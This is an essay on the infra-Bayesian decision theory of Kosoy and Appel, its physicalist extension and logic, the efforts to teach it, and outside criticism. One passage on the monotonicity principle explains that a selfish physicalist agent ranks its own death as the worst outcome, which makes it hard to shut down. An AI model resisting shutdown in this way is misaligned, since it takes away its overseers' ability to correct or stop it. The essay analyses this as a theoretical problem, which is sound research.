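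The *bridge transform* derives α from the hypothesis. It turns beliefs about pairs (y, x) into beliefs about triples (y, α, x), where y always belongs to α. The idea is that if nothing physical depends on a program's output, the output could have been different while everything physical stayed the same. A measure θ on triples therefore has to pass a test for every function s that swaps computational universes for others. One replaces each y with s(y), discards the triples in which s(y) isn't in α, ignores α, and checks that the hypothesis allows what is left:

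$$\theta\in\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)\iff \mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\Big(\chi_{\{y\in\alpha\}}\,(s\times\mathrm{id})_*\,\theta\Big)\in\Theta\quad\text{for every } s:\Gamma\to\Gamma.$$

In one example, a universe contains one lamp and one program that outputs 0 or 1. The lamp is more likely to be on if the output is 1, and the agent assigns no probabilities to the output.

| | Probability if the output is 1 | Probability if the output is 0 | Most that can go to "not running" |
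|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lamp off | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Suppose the output is 1. If the program isn't running, the hypothesis must still allow the outcome when the output is changed to 0. With an output of 0, the lamp is on with a probability of only 0.2, so at most 0.2 of the original 0.9 can go to "on, and the program isn't running". By the same test, at most 0.1 can go to "off, and the program isn't running". These add up to 0.3, so the program runs with a probability of at least 0.7. Kosoy and Appel prove that, with one program and two possible outputs, this minimum is always the total variation distance between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ. The minimum is 0.7 here because the lamp behaves just as it would if it copied the output 70% of the time and otherwise came on at random with a probability of two thirds.

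The test requires Knightian uncertainty. If the agent were certain that the output is 1, changing it to 0 would always produce something the agent had ruled out, so the agent would have to conclude that the program is running even if the output had no effect on the lamp. In a comment under the post, Kosoy says that on Bayesian hypotheses more or less all programs are always running, and that the answer to whether the universe is running 2 + 2 is always yes.

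A physicalist agent locates itself in the world by working out in which histories its own source code runs. Its losses also depend on which computations run, because different hypotheses may describe physical states in different terms. For example, an agent that wants paperclips might do best to model the world with a theory of quantum fields that has no term for paperclips. An agent that wants diamonds would care whether the world runs computations that simulate diamonds, as defined by some theory of physics. When comparing policies, the agent takes responsibility only for what it does in histories its code has really been through, not for copies with fake memories.

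Kosoy and Appel checked that this agrees with the earlier theory where it should. If a hypothesis comes from a set of ordinary environments, and the agent's computer doesn't simulate the agent, a selfish physicalist agent assigns each policy the same loss as a Cartesian one. This agreement no longer holds when the environment contains a predictor such as the one in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor simulates a selfish agent, the simulation also runs the agent's code, so what happens in it can count as the agent's own loss.

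They also define a program's intelligence, relative to a prior and a loss function, as the negative logarithm of the probability that a randomly drawn policy does at least as well as the program's own. With base-2 logarithms, a program scores 10 if only one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well.

Even readers interested in the post's subject found it hard to follow. One, who was interested in naturalized induction, found infra-Bayesianism too confusing to comment on and described meeting "a giant wall of math that you have no intuition for". Another forgot what the symbols meant soon after reading their definitions and asked for an explanation of the main difficulty without symbols. When Filan interviewed Kosoy again for AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), they first went back over the basics of infra-Bayesianism.

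### The monotonicity principle

The difficulty is that the bridge transform sets a minimum for how much computation runs but no maximum. In the lamp universe, the agent's belief allows any probability from 0.7 to 1 that the program runs. An agent can therefore be sure that a program is running, but never that it isn't. Kosoy and Appel chose this deliberately because they want a more detailed description of the world to narrow the agent's beliefs without ever contradicting them. A closer look at the lamp, for example, might reveal some tiny feature that depends on the program's output.

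Suppose the agent loses r if the program runs and n if it doesn't. Its worst-case expected loss is

$$\max_{0.7\le p\le 1}\big[\,p\,r+(1-p)\,n\,\big].$$

If the program is something good, with r = 0 and n = 1, the worst case is 0.3, and the agent can reduce it by making the lamp follow the output more closely. If the program simulates someone suffering, with r = 1 and n = 0, the worst case is 1, and disconnecting the lamp from the program doesn't reduce it, because p can then be anything from 0 to 1. The agent therefore acts as if not running the program were just as bad as running it.

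In general, the agent's worst case stays the same if each situation's loss is replaced by the highest loss among all situations in which at least the same computations run. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that the loss never fall when fewer computations run, so the agent can't prefer that fewer run. They call this requirement the *monotonicity principle*.

In Kosoy's example, a selfish agent can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green one. Having both must be at least as good as having either alone, and having neither must be the worst outcome, however unpleasant the green room is. For a selfish agent, then, death is always the worst outcome, and an extra copy of itself never makes things worse. Kosoy and Appel note that this is an obstacle to getting such an agent to shut down. For an agent that cares about others, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything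 it cares about. Human values seem different, since people can imagine worlds so full of suffering that it would be better if those worlds didn't exist.

The 2021 post lists four possible responses, roughly from most to least plausible. The first is that perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans aren't perfect physicalists because evolution didn't require it. The second is that the formalism is wrong. The third is that an agent can never be certain that death is the end, so an apparent preference for not existing is really a belief in some kind of afterlife. The fourth is that people should accept the principle. Kosoy and Appel also argue that an AI acting on a monotonic version of its user's values would usually do nearly what the user wants. It would go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and something worse, but they think matters would already have gone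 badly wrong by then. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some of them bad, but they think it would seldom have a reason to. The exception they admit is an AI looking for a compromise between users, which might build each of them a separate world, and Alice's world could contain atrocities against Bob.

A year later Kosoy still called this the strongest objection to the formalism and said that every solution she knew of required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

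Matolcsi's *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023) argues that the problem extends beyond physicalism. He assumes that torturing many identical copies of a person in the same way is less than proportionally worse than torturing one. For instance, double-checking every step of a simulation runs it twice but hardly seems to double the harm. He then imagines an infra-Bayesian agent that can get a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing him for a hundred years. The agent assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, such as the insides of quarks, so it acts as if quarks already contained an enormous number of copies of this torture. If the badness grows with the square root of the number of copies and there are already a trillion, one more adds only half a millionth of the badness of a first copy. The agent doesn't assume that quarks contain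 ice cream, because that would be good, so the ice cream keeps its full value and the agent accepts the bargain.

Matolcsi concedes that very large universes cause difficulties for any theory that adds up welfare. But an ordinary Bayesian would have no reason to expect more hidden torture than hidden ice cream, and would refuse. Counting every copy in full would also repair the argument's starting point, but this is hard to do under physicalism, which treats an experience that happens twice the same as one that happens once. He thinks the problem points to a serious weakness in infra-Bayesianism even with that repair.

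Kosoy replied that the conclusion follows only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows anything to be simulated somewhere. Physicalism assumes this because the assumption makes beliefs behave well when the agent moves to a more detailed description of the world. She conjectured that this matters for learning, but did not know whether it is necessary. She added that nobody should build a powerful autonomous AI on the first philosophical assumptions she had thought of.

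Her reply seems right about the 2020 theory. One of its hypotheses could be that quarks contain no minds. If the agent gave this a weight of one half, the torture would keep about half its badness, more than enough to outweigh an ice cream. The agent would need to start with such a hypothesis, since it could hardly inspect every quark. For the general theory, Matolcsi's objection therefore shows that the prior needs to be chosen carefully. The objection is decisive against the 2021 physicalism, because every hypothesis there allows every program to run.

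Kosoy and Appel later added a note to their post saying that there seem to be ways to avoid the principle, and Ogren develops one in detail. His hypotheses are directly about which outputs are correct and which computations run. They must satisfy two conditions: the correct outputs must be among those the physical world allows, and the agent can't be confident of an output unless the computation that produces it runs. A hypothesis doesn't have to allow for everything running. To get such a hypothesis from a joint belief about physics and programs, he keeps only the members of the bridge transform in which as little as possible runs, then adds what the two conditions require. If the lamp ignores the program, the agent now concludes that the program isn't running, so an agent that dislikes the program has a reason to disconnect the lamp.

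Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar step in 2021 and called it a "cheap" escape. An agent that concludes from a coarse description that a program isn't running may have to retract that conclusion when it looks at the atoms, and they expected such retractions to interfere with learning in some way. The 2021 post has no learning theorem that could settle whether they do. It sets out the basic properties of the bridge transform for finite sets and leaves regret bounds for later.

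Physicalism led to further work. Of the thirteen research directions at the end of the 2021 post, five have later notes pointing to progress, including those on avoiding monotonicity and handling quantum physics. The direction on learning guarantees for physicalist agents has no such note. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the framework to a toy quantum system that contains an agent. Unlike the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation, the approach doesn't treat particular measurable quantities as more real than others, though its author disclaims expertise in the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Kosoy also based a proposal for aligning AI, called PreDCA, on physicalism. In a comment a year after the original post, she called it the most promising direction she knew, but reported little progress on physicalism's open problems because she had spent most of the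 year on regret bounds for bandits.

### Beliefs as statements in a logic

Kosoy sketched *infra-Bayesian logic* in a short forum note. Participants in SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, expanded the sketch in *Infra-Bayesian Logic* (2023) and tried to fix problems she had noticed.

In ordinary logic, a statement about the elements of a set picks out those for which it is true. In infra-Bayesian logic, it stands for a belief about them, which is a set of measures like those in physicalism. "A or B" stands for the Knightian mixture of two beliefs, and "A and B" stands for the measures they have in common. Some laws of ordinary logic then fail, including the law that "A and (B or C)" always means the same as "(A and B) or (A and C)". Let A be the belief that a coin is fair, B that it always lands heads, and C that it always lands tails. "B or C" allows any chance of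 heads, so "A and (B or C)" is the same as A. But no probability distribution satisfies both A and B, or both A and C. "A and B" and "A and C" contain only measures that add up to one half or less, so their mixture, "(A and B) or (A and C)", does not include the fair coin.

The logic was meant to supply a notion of simplicity. AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal Bayesian agent, gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. An infra-Bayesian counterpart needs a measure of length for hypotheses that leave some things unspecified, and the trainees proposed using the length of a hypothesis's description in the logic. One of their examples, which a few sentences of the logic describe exactly, is a system with two hidden states, A and B. At each step it tries to switch to the other state and fails with some unknown probability of at most 1/3. If it starts in A, it is in B after one step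 with a probability of at least 2/3 and back in A after two steps with a probability of at least 4/9. After t steps this lower bound falls to (2/3)ᵗ, because the agent observes nothing that reveals the state.

Kosoy wanted a *higher-order* logic, in which statements can also be about other statements. To interpret such a logic, the trainees needed a *category*, a collection of spaces and permitted maps between them in which applying one permitted map after another gives a permitted map. "And", "or", "for all" and the other logical operations all had to be permitted maps. A map from X to Y also turns statements about Y into statements about X, an operation called *pullback*. Pulling back through two maps in turn had to give the same result as pulling back through their combination, a property called *functoriality*. Every category the trainees tried failed at least one of these requirements.

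| Spaces and maps | What failed |
|---|---|
| Compact Polish spaces (a broad class that includes finite sets and closed intervals) with continuous maps | "And", "for all" and pullback aren't always continuous |
| The same spaces, with discontinuous maps permitted | Functoriality |
| Spaces with an order, and increasing maps that may jump upwards at a limit | Functoriality |
| Metric spaces with a modified notion of belief, and maps that never increase distances | "And" is continuous but can increase distances |
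| The same, with maps that may stretch distances by up to a fixed factor | Combined maps exceed the factor, and functoriality fails when the factor is 2 |
| The same, with other ways to measure distances between pairs | The map from x to (x, x), which equality requires, increases distances |

The first failure is that conjunction is not continuous. The statements that a number is exactly ½ − 1/n and that it is exactly ½ + 1/n contradict each other for every n, so their conjunction is always false. As n grows, both approach the statement that the number is ½, but the conjunction of that statement with itself can be true.

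The second kind of failure occurs when functions are allowed to have jumps. Beliefs must be closed sets, but pulling one back through a jump may leave out a boundary point, which must then be added. In one of the trainees' counterexamples, pulling a statement back through two step functions one at a time gives the interval from 0 to 2/3, while pulling it back through the combined function gives the interval from 0 to 1/3. The results differ because the boundary point added after the first step is the value that the other function takes on the whole middle third.

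The trainees couldn't tell whether these failures were technical accidents or signs of something deeper. A first-order logic on finite sets does work, and it covers all their examples. It can't simply be extended to higher orders, because the beliefs about even a two-element set form an infinite space, where the trouble with limits returns. The trainees also describe another route to an infra-Bayesian AIXI. It measures a hypothesis by the length of a program that can consult an unknown oracle, so it doesn't need the logic. Work on the higher-order logic seems to have stopped there. Ogren's 2025 definitions build on the bridge transform and use none of the logic.

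## Who did the work, and how newcomers were brought in, 2020 to 2026

The trainees who worked on the logic and Marcus Ogren, who revised physicalism, are among the few people besides the originators who have extended the theory. LessWrong users can tag posts by subject, and the page for the *Infra-Bayesianism* tag gives a rough idea of who has written about the theory and when. A copy from May 2026 lists 69 posts.

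Eleven of these contain only proofs for another post, so the count below treats each as part of the post it supports. The count leaves out an essay on the earlier history of rationalism, which is unrelated to the theory. Of the remaining 57 posts, nine list no author, apparently because several people wrote them. Three are clearly the originators' work: the 2020 introduction, a set of exercises that Appel describes as his, and the announcement of a joint paper. The table counts the other six as other people's, although an originator may have contributed to some of them. Reading times are the site's own estimates and include the proofs. The last column counts research papers since 2020 that develop the theory and have an originator as an author.

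| Year | Posts by the originators | Posts by others | Minutes of reading, originators | Minutes of reading, others | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | 0 | 296 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 3 | 3 | 184 | 91 | 0 |
| 2022 | 2 | 10 | 22 | 103 | 0 |
| 2023 | 3 | 15 | 83 | 137 | 0 |
| 2024 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 98 | 1 |
| 2025 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 147 | 2 |
| 2026 (posts to May, papers to October) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
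| Total | 15 | 42 | 588 | 576 | 4 |

The originators wrote about a quarter of the posts but half of the text. Their share of the research is larger, because the other half of the text includes two interviews with Kosoy, a job advertisement, a prize contest and a long explanation of a different researcher's alignment plan. (Posts that only link to a PDF or a paper count as a minute or two of reading, which understates both sides.) More than four fifths of the originators' text dates from 2020 and 2021. Since 2024 they have used the forum almost only for announcements and have put their results in papers, which use more conventional vocabulary. Kosoy wrote two of the four papers alone, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) and *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025). She wrote *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) with Appel, and the 2026 paper on computational tractability with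 Vinayak Pathak. Judging by the 2026 paper's references, some of her earlier work has now been peer reviewed, at the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025 and the Conference on Learning Theory in 2026.

The tag page lists 22 people other than the originators. Brittany Gelb has five posts, David Matolcsi has four, and nobody else has more than two. Only three of the 22 have posts in more than one calendar year: Filan, who conducted the interviews, and the users ViktoriaMalyasova and Yegreg. The unnamed co-authors might add a few.

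Newcomers came to the work in different ways. Appel, the first collaborator, began by explaining Kosoy's earlier posts. The work on logic came out of SERI MATS, where Kosoy is a mentor, and Yegreg's first tagged post came out of a research sprint there in February 2023. A year later Yegreg applied physicalism to quantum mechanics. Someone who posts as Lorxus wrote a long new explanation of the theory, then entered a prize competition run by ALTER, an Israeli charity where Kosoy directs AI research. The 2026 paper lists Pathak as a member of CORAL, Kosoy's laboratory.

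### A small group with several addresses

In the 2022 interview for AXRP, Filan asked Kosoy how she does research. Her answer covered how she develops ideas, but not the details and writing, which Appel handled. She turns an informal question into mathematics, works on the mathematics, and changes the assumptions if the answer makes no sense for the original question. She starts with the strongest simplifying assumptions she can find that still leave something non-trivial to prove, then removes them one at a time once she has proved it. The later papers on bandits look more like products of this method than the 2020 posts, which began with the general theory. Filan also asked whether anyone else's research fitted well with hers. Kosoy said she wasn't aware of much, and mentioned a recent post by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher.

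Kosoy was still with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2022. According to her profile on the website of MATS, a training programme, she leads research at CORAL, directs AI research at ALTER, and is a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion. She says there that her doctoral research and her work for CORAL and ALTER are "one and the same". The doctorate has brought infra-Bayesianism closer to mainstream learning theory. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* she thanks Moran for suggesting two established problems and techniques to look at.

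CORAL stands for Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated request for donations, Kosoy listed the team as herself and Appel and put CORAL's spending over the past year at about $400,000. The money came from ARIA (a British public agency for speculative research), a donor lottery managed by Effective Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund paid Kosoy directly. All of these funders except ARIA have close ties to the effective altruism movement and the AI safety community.

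The request was for a year's salary and costs for a third researcher, whom Kosoy planned to train. It raised no money and drew no comments. Pathak's affiliation suggests that the group found a third researcher anyway, but for most of the period only two people worked steadily on the theory, and one of them was also explaining it to others.

### The first ways in

In 2020, Diffractor and Kosoy warned that their sequence of posts builds new concepts on earlier ones, as a mathematics textbook does, and that nobody could read it in one sitting. They offered to go through it with a group on a chat server called MIRIxDiscord, where they would answer questions and hoped to find collaborators. They described plenty of work that was ready to start, but they invited readers with "the relevant math skills". A later job advertisement lists these skills as mainly topology, functional analysis, measure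 theory and convex analysis, which mathematics students usually meet late in a first degree or after it.

Adam Shimi posted the first outside explanation, *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, in January 2021. He thought the originators were good at giving intuitions, but that the theory was hard to follow because it was complex and because they mentioned its links to earlier research only briefly. He recommended setting aside between two hours and an afternoon even for his summary.

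His main simplification was to assume finitely many outcomes. A measure is then a list of numbers, one per outcome, and an a-measure is the same list with b added at the end. To value a payoff, the agent lists its value for each outcome, adds a 1 at the end, and takes the dot product with every a-measure in the set. The smallest result is the lower expectation. In the earlier example with outcomes A1, A0 and B, suppose the agent has ruled out B and would have earned 1 there. P then becomes (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) and Q becomes (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), where the last number is a sure payoff instead of a probability. The bet on A0 is the list (0, 1, 1), which gives 0.6 with P and 0.9 with Q, so it is worth 0.6 before rescaling. This takes only school arithmetic and avoids the functional analysis that the originators needed because an agent's possible histories may be infinite.

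Shimi used the simplification to follow a single path through the theory, up to Newcomb's problem. He didn't attempt the proofs or the results on learning, and he warned that he might not have understood everything. He also noted that he had been confused because the 2020 posts never explicitly state that the sets a belief function assigns to policies are, under certain conditions, infradistributions. A reader could therefore finish both technical posts without connecting their main objects.

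Two months later Filan published his first interview with Kosoy. Listeners need to know only what a probability distribution is, and Filan stops her to ask for definitions of embedded agency, decision theory and ergodicity. She explains credal sets with an interval of probabilities, say from 0.3 to 0.45, and with a hypothesis that fixes every other bit of a sequence. She accidentally switches the odd and even bits during the explanation, which a listener could easily mistake for a subtle point. The interview explains the reasons for the theory and gives a fair account of Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't cover the update rule. Kosoy mentions this near the end, and Filan refers listeners to the posts.

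The interview helped at least two people who had struggled with the written posts. One reader called it the first thing on the subject that they "didn't bounce off". The editor of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, wrote that it had finally let him understand the posts well enough to summarise them. Filan offered it as background to the posts, not as a replacement.

### Hiring someone to explain it

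By March 2022 the originators' colleagues had decided that explaining the theory better required a paid employee. Abram Demski wrote in *Job Offering* that infra-Bayesianism was very promising but had "a communication problem". Several people had told him that they had given up on the existing texts, and he was tempted to call this "a near-universal experience". He partly included himself. He had worked carefully through the first three posts and returned to his notes more than once, but still couldn't apply the concepts confidently in his own research. Demski is probably the best single witness to how hard the texts were to learn from, because he works on closely related problems, wanted to use the theory, and could ask its originators questions.

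The person hired would work for MIRI, writing new explanations from the ground up, helping with a textbook and exercises, and editing further posts. Applicants had to be able to understand all the mathematics, so the job was open only to people who could get through the existing texts. One commenter objected to this requirement and proposed a wiki, where people who understood one part could improve its explanation.

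The other comments came from readers who had struggled with the theory. One had assumed that the posts reported on an established field and had searched for recorded lectures on "inframeasure theory". After finding none, this reader realised that the posts were original research, but still couldn't say what an inframeasure was. Another, with a background in mathematics and a past interest in rigorous alignment work, had also given up and doubted that the theory was worth the time for anyone who didn't already know what it was about. A third asked for an article of five to fifteen pages that would convey the main insight and leave some things informal, as the short version of the paper on logical induction had done. Someone later asked whether the advertisement had led to a hire who went on to produce anything, and the reply was "Yes", with no details.

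Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, shared the advertisement outside the forum, on a chat server for category theorists. Rogers remarked that AI safety had a few very advanced mathematical frameworks that only a small number of people could access, and thought category theorists might be able to spot flaws in the abstractions. Little seems to have come of this, except perhaps the entry *infra-Bayesianism* on nLab, a wiki that many category theorists use. The entry gives the theory's purpose and its relation to credal sets in a few sentences and contains no mathematics.

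Two larger teaching efforts appeared that September: a series of videos for beginners and *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*. The announcement of the videos received more votes than any other post devoted to the theory alone. In a comment under the 2020 introduction, Appel had described the exercises as everything a reader needs "to reinvent a good chunk of the theory yourself". He thought that solving them taught more than "slogging through the old posts". They contain little motivation or philosophy, so they suit readers who already want to learn the theory. Appel said he hadn't calibrated their difficulty, because few people had worked through all of them and told him where they got stuck. He was also writing what he called a living textbook, which he would revise as the theory improved. When a course organiser asked for a public copy, Appel suggested the exercises instead. The tag page lists no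 second part of the exercises and no textbook.

Kosoy was recruiting a researcher at the same time. *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda* (2022) offered between $60,000 and $180,000 a year, funded by a grant to ALTER from the FTX Future Fund's regranting programme. Candidates needed a record of proving original theorems and had to "achieve results with minimal or no guidance". Asked whom she would pick if she could have anyone, Kosoy named Maria-Florina Balcan and Constantinos Daskalakis, both prominent theoretical computer scientists. A master's student in computer science with a first degree in mathematics asked whether to apply, and was told that the position was for people who could already contribute at a very high level, but that there might be help with finding funds to study.

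Another commenter asked how to acquire the skills. The answer was to start with the second of the 2020 posts and go through the sequence, or to start with a thread on how to learn mathematics if not comfortable with the mathematics. Demski had reported a month earlier that almost everybody gave up on those posts.

### Rewriting the theory for other readers

Other people published explanations before the official one appeared. A writer who posts as Jan tried to explain the theory without any advanced mathematics. *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* (May 2022) assumes a French secondary-school education and takes seven minutes to read. In its example, someone looking for a phone in a dark room has two bell-shaped guesses about where it is, then sees a red light blink. Jan applies the update rule to both guesses and plots the results. The post leaves out convexity, the Nirvana trick and, more seriously,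 how the agent chooses.

That omission seems to have misled Jan. When g, the payoff for what didn't happen, is 1 instead of 0, the plot shows a sharp rise for the guess that explained the light badly. That guess has gained b, a sure payoff, which makes a hypothesis *less* likely to be the worst case. Jan instead takes the rise as a form of caution, in which unlikely hypotheses gain importance because they might be dangerous. In the example with P and Q, Q explains the observation worse and so gets the larger constant if B would have paid 1, which is why the agent then values its bets by P. Anyone who learns the update rule without maximin could easily make this mistake. Jan had read the originators' motivation for the rule at least twice without understanding its first part. A commenter under the post came away more confused and advised making the explanation either less formal or more formal.

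Lorxus's *Untangling Infrabayesianism* (August 2023) is a 28-page PDF of about 12,000 words. It assumes some decision theory, linear algebra, basic topology and a little measure theory. As a quick test, readers should know how the Lebesgue integral is defined and why no sensible theory of measure can assign a size to every set of real numbers. Lorxus names three obstacles in the 2020 posts: notation that is often "unclear, unintuitive, or just plain lacking", philosophical puzzles scattered throughout, and mathematics that gets denser as it goes on. The PDF replaces most of the notation and ends with a dictionary between the two systems. Lorxus considers it an advantage not to have studied the original too closely.

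The comments show how hard it is to choose a level. Several are about the test, because a reader didn't follow Lorxus's explanation of the sets that can't be measured. Another reader, who knew some linear algebra but got lost in topology soon after the definition of an open set, couldn't follow the original posts or the PDF. This reader guessed that an agent keeps a convex set of distributions, discards those that the observations rule out, and chooses by the lowest expected value among the rest. They suspected that this was wrong but didn't know why. The guess is mostly right. It would work for an agent that makes one plan at the start and follows it, but it leaves out λ and b, which an agent needs if it updates as it goes.

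A third reader asked for a one-page introduction, saying that few people would begin a long mathematical paper without knowing what the theory promised. Lorxus eventually replied that it might no longer make sense to write an introduction because the foundations had changed so much, a problem for anybody re-explaining the theory. Appel kept finding better ways to put things and believed he could now explain much of the theory better than the posts did. These improvements were good for the theory but left the published explanations out of date.

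Other attempts to explain the theory in these years included a distillation by Thomas Larsen in May 2022, a contest with a $500 prize for explaining it in the language of game theory, a very non-technical explanation by Matolcsi, and an elementary companion to Lorxus's PDF. Kosoy posted video lectures on her wider agenda in October 2024, and an online course in learning theory followed in January 2025.

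Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* is the introduction that the originators now recommend. She posted its five parts between May and December 2025. The first explains the problem, and the second teaches the classical reinforcement learning theory that the 2020 posts assumed readers knew. The third introduces sets of distributions and the corresponding definitions of regret and learnability. The fourth covers worlds with a fixed collection of states in which the agent knows only a credal set for what each action leads to. Gelb gives an algorithm for finding the best policy when the number of steps is limited. She also shows how an agent can group many states together, make no assumptions about the details within each group, and still have a guarantee about how well it will do in the full world. The fifth part extends the theory from credal sets to measures that add up to less than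 one, and works through repeated versions of Newcomb's problem and related problems.

Gelb's whole sequence takes 79 minutes to read by the site's estimate, plus 24 for the proofs, which she keeps in separate posts. The four posts from 2020 take 143 minutes, plus 153 for proofs. Gelb's sequence is shorter mostly because it stays with credal sets until the last part. Her outline leaves out the general update rule, physicalism and the logic. Readers still need to be comfortable with limits, expected values and some topology. Those who finish it will be well prepared for the recent papers, but will know only part of the theory from 2020 and 2021.

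### How much the writing was to blame

Strong testimony from Demski, mathematicians and people who admired the work indicates that the 2020 posts drove readers away. One reviewer called the sequence their favourite work of its kind from 2020, "and I say this without actually understanding it". The originators agree, at least about the notation. However, most of these reports appear under posts that asked for them, where people who understood the theory had no reason to comment.

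LessWrong scores support the same conclusion, but they are imperfect evidence. A score is a sum of weighted votes, not a count of readers, and people can vote for a post they haven't finished. The four posts of 2020 scored 111, 41, 22 and 22, and received 62, 20, 7 and 1 comments. The offer of a job explaining the theory scored 130, and the beginners' videos scored 140. It seems that many more people wanted somebody to explain the theory than were prepared to read it. But scores fall over most long sequences, including Gelb's, which was written to be readable and whose parts scored 57, 29, 41, 41 and 16.

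Shimi thought most of the difficulty came from the theory itself, so it may have been unavoidable. In the discussion under the job advertisement, Demski argued that getting guarantees for agents in worlds too complex to compute had required generalising credal sets until they had a good update rule. Kosoy was unsure. She replied that a good update rule was nice to have, but that good learning algorithms seemed more important in practice, and that it was unclear how general the sets had to be. Physicalism seemed to need something broader than credal sets, while her first results on learning suggested something narrower. She also pointed out that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had published an equivalent update rule in 1993, stated in terms of rankings of actions and without a-measures.

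Her later work largely supports her doubt. Kosoy and Pathak define their problem in about a page, using only credal sets, and never update an infradistribution. So much of what stopped readers in 2020 was not needed for the theory's later results, though the originators could hardly have known which part. An economist who had read Gilboa and Schmeidler might even have found the central idea familiar if the posts had presented it in their terms.

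Few of the people who got through the material went on to do more, which the difficulty of the writing can't explain. Matolcsi learned the theory well enough to prove things about it, then published a mostly critical review. Jan found the ideas intriguing but moved on, because there was much else to explore and perhaps not much time before advanced AI. Of the 22 named outsiders, 19 posted in only one year. Filan's acquaintances told him in 2022 that they were putting off reading the posts because they looked "a bit mathy" and because they weren't sure what they would get out of them. Clearer text would remove only the first reason. There was also little room for anyone who stayed. The group wanted people who could produce original theorems without supervision. It lacked the staff to train others and, when Kosoy asked for funding, the money to do so.

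Gelb's sequence is the best test so far of whether better teaching material brings in newcomers, since it removed the obsolete notation and supplied the missing background. The infra-Bayesianism tag gained one post, on a related subject, in the five months after the sequence's last part, though that is a short time to learn a theory and write something new about it. At least one group of students has cited her, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026).

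## What informed outsiders said about its value

David Matolcsi is the most useful critic of the theory because he worked through the difficult texts and still advised newcomers not to start with it. He came from pure mathematics and spent three and a half months at SERI MATS with Kosoy as his mentor, mostly reading and thinking about infra-Bayesianism. In February 2023 he published a mostly critical review of the programme, along with *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, which examines what infra-Bayesian learners provably do. He didn't claim to understand the theory in detail, and he reported that Kosoy had said only three people fully understood the 2020 sequence.

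He mainly complained that the theory had few results. It had plenty of definitions and some conjectures, but he could very rarely prove a good property for infra-Bayesian agents that he couldn't also prove for AIXI. He thought this was natural, since the problems were hard and basically two people had worked on them for a few years, and he found the output impressive by that standard. But he saw little reason, apart from Kosoy's hunch, for a newcomer to prefer her framework to one of their own. He advised new researchers to choose a problem, work on it alone for a while, and look at infra-Bayesianism once they got stuck.

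### Is worst-case choice too pessimistic?

A commenter on Diffractor and Kosoy's introduction imagined an agent choosing between gambling machines while a meteor might come through the ceiling at any moment. If the agent has no probability estimate for the meteor, it plans for the worst case, in which the meteor hits. It would then care only about actions that still matter to someone about to die, such as saying goodbye.

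The reply accepts this for an agent whose only hypothesis leaves the meteor open. An agent with a prior over several hypotheses behaves differently. Suppose it gives 95% to the hypothesis that the machines work as usual and 5% to the hypothesis that anything may happen. It values an action a at

$$0.95\,V_{\text{usual}}(a)+0.05\,V_{\text{anything}}(a).$$

If the second term is the same for every action, it doesn't affect which action is best. The same is true of a meteor that brings everlasting bliss whatever the agent does. If the agent values goodbyes a little even when it is doomed, it will call its parents when calling would leave it almost as well off in the usual world. Otherwise, it will go on playing.

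Another defence on the forum is that the theory assumes the worst "only of that which is not only unknown but unknowable". For example, one hypothesis might put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke in the next few seconds, and an agent that learned it could plan accordingly. The same defence applies to Ingrid, who declined Omega's bets because she had no opinion on how Omega picks its questions. Suppose she gives weight w to the hypothesis that Omega picks at random and the rest to the hypothesis that it may pick in any way. A single bet is then worth 0.05w − 0.475(1 − w) dollars, so she accepts once w is above about 90%. Over many rounds, low regret under the first hypothesis requires her to bet often enough to learn that betting makes money.

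These replies answer the simple charge of pessimism, but they depend on which hypotheses the agent starts with. Matolcsi's own objection is about good events that none of the agent's hypotheses explain. In his example, an agent has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. It is raining and the agent has just stubbed its toe, which fits its assumption that an adversary, whom infra-Bayesians call Murphy, controls everything it can't model. When the rain stops, the agent suspects a trick to make it touch the stove, and keeps its hand away. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. The sunshine and the coin are together worth more to the agent than an unburnt hand, so Murphy would never have allowed both just to get the hand burnt. The agent has no plan for this situation, and the guarantee no longer rules out touching the stove.

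Kosoy first replied that an agent touches the stove because it is exploring, which it must do to learn, and that early chemists may also have looked foolish. Matolcsi answered that his agent had finished exploring and that a change in the weather shouldn't undo what it had learned. Kosoy then agreed that low regret doesn't rule out the behaviour. She added that a natural algorithm picks a plausible hypothesis and follows the best policy under that hypothesis, so it would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis favoured doing so.

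She also gave a small example of the problem. The agent loses nothing when it observes p and loses 1 when it observes q. Action a adds no loss, and action b adds 0.1. An agent that knows nothing about its world has to allow for seeing q forever, so the worst case for always taking a is a loss of 1 per step. A policy that takes b after seeing p and a otherwise has the same worst case, because Murphy could inflict the loss of 0.1 only by showing the agent p, which would spare it the loss of 1. Maximin therefore can't distinguish this wasteful policy from the sensible one of always taking a.

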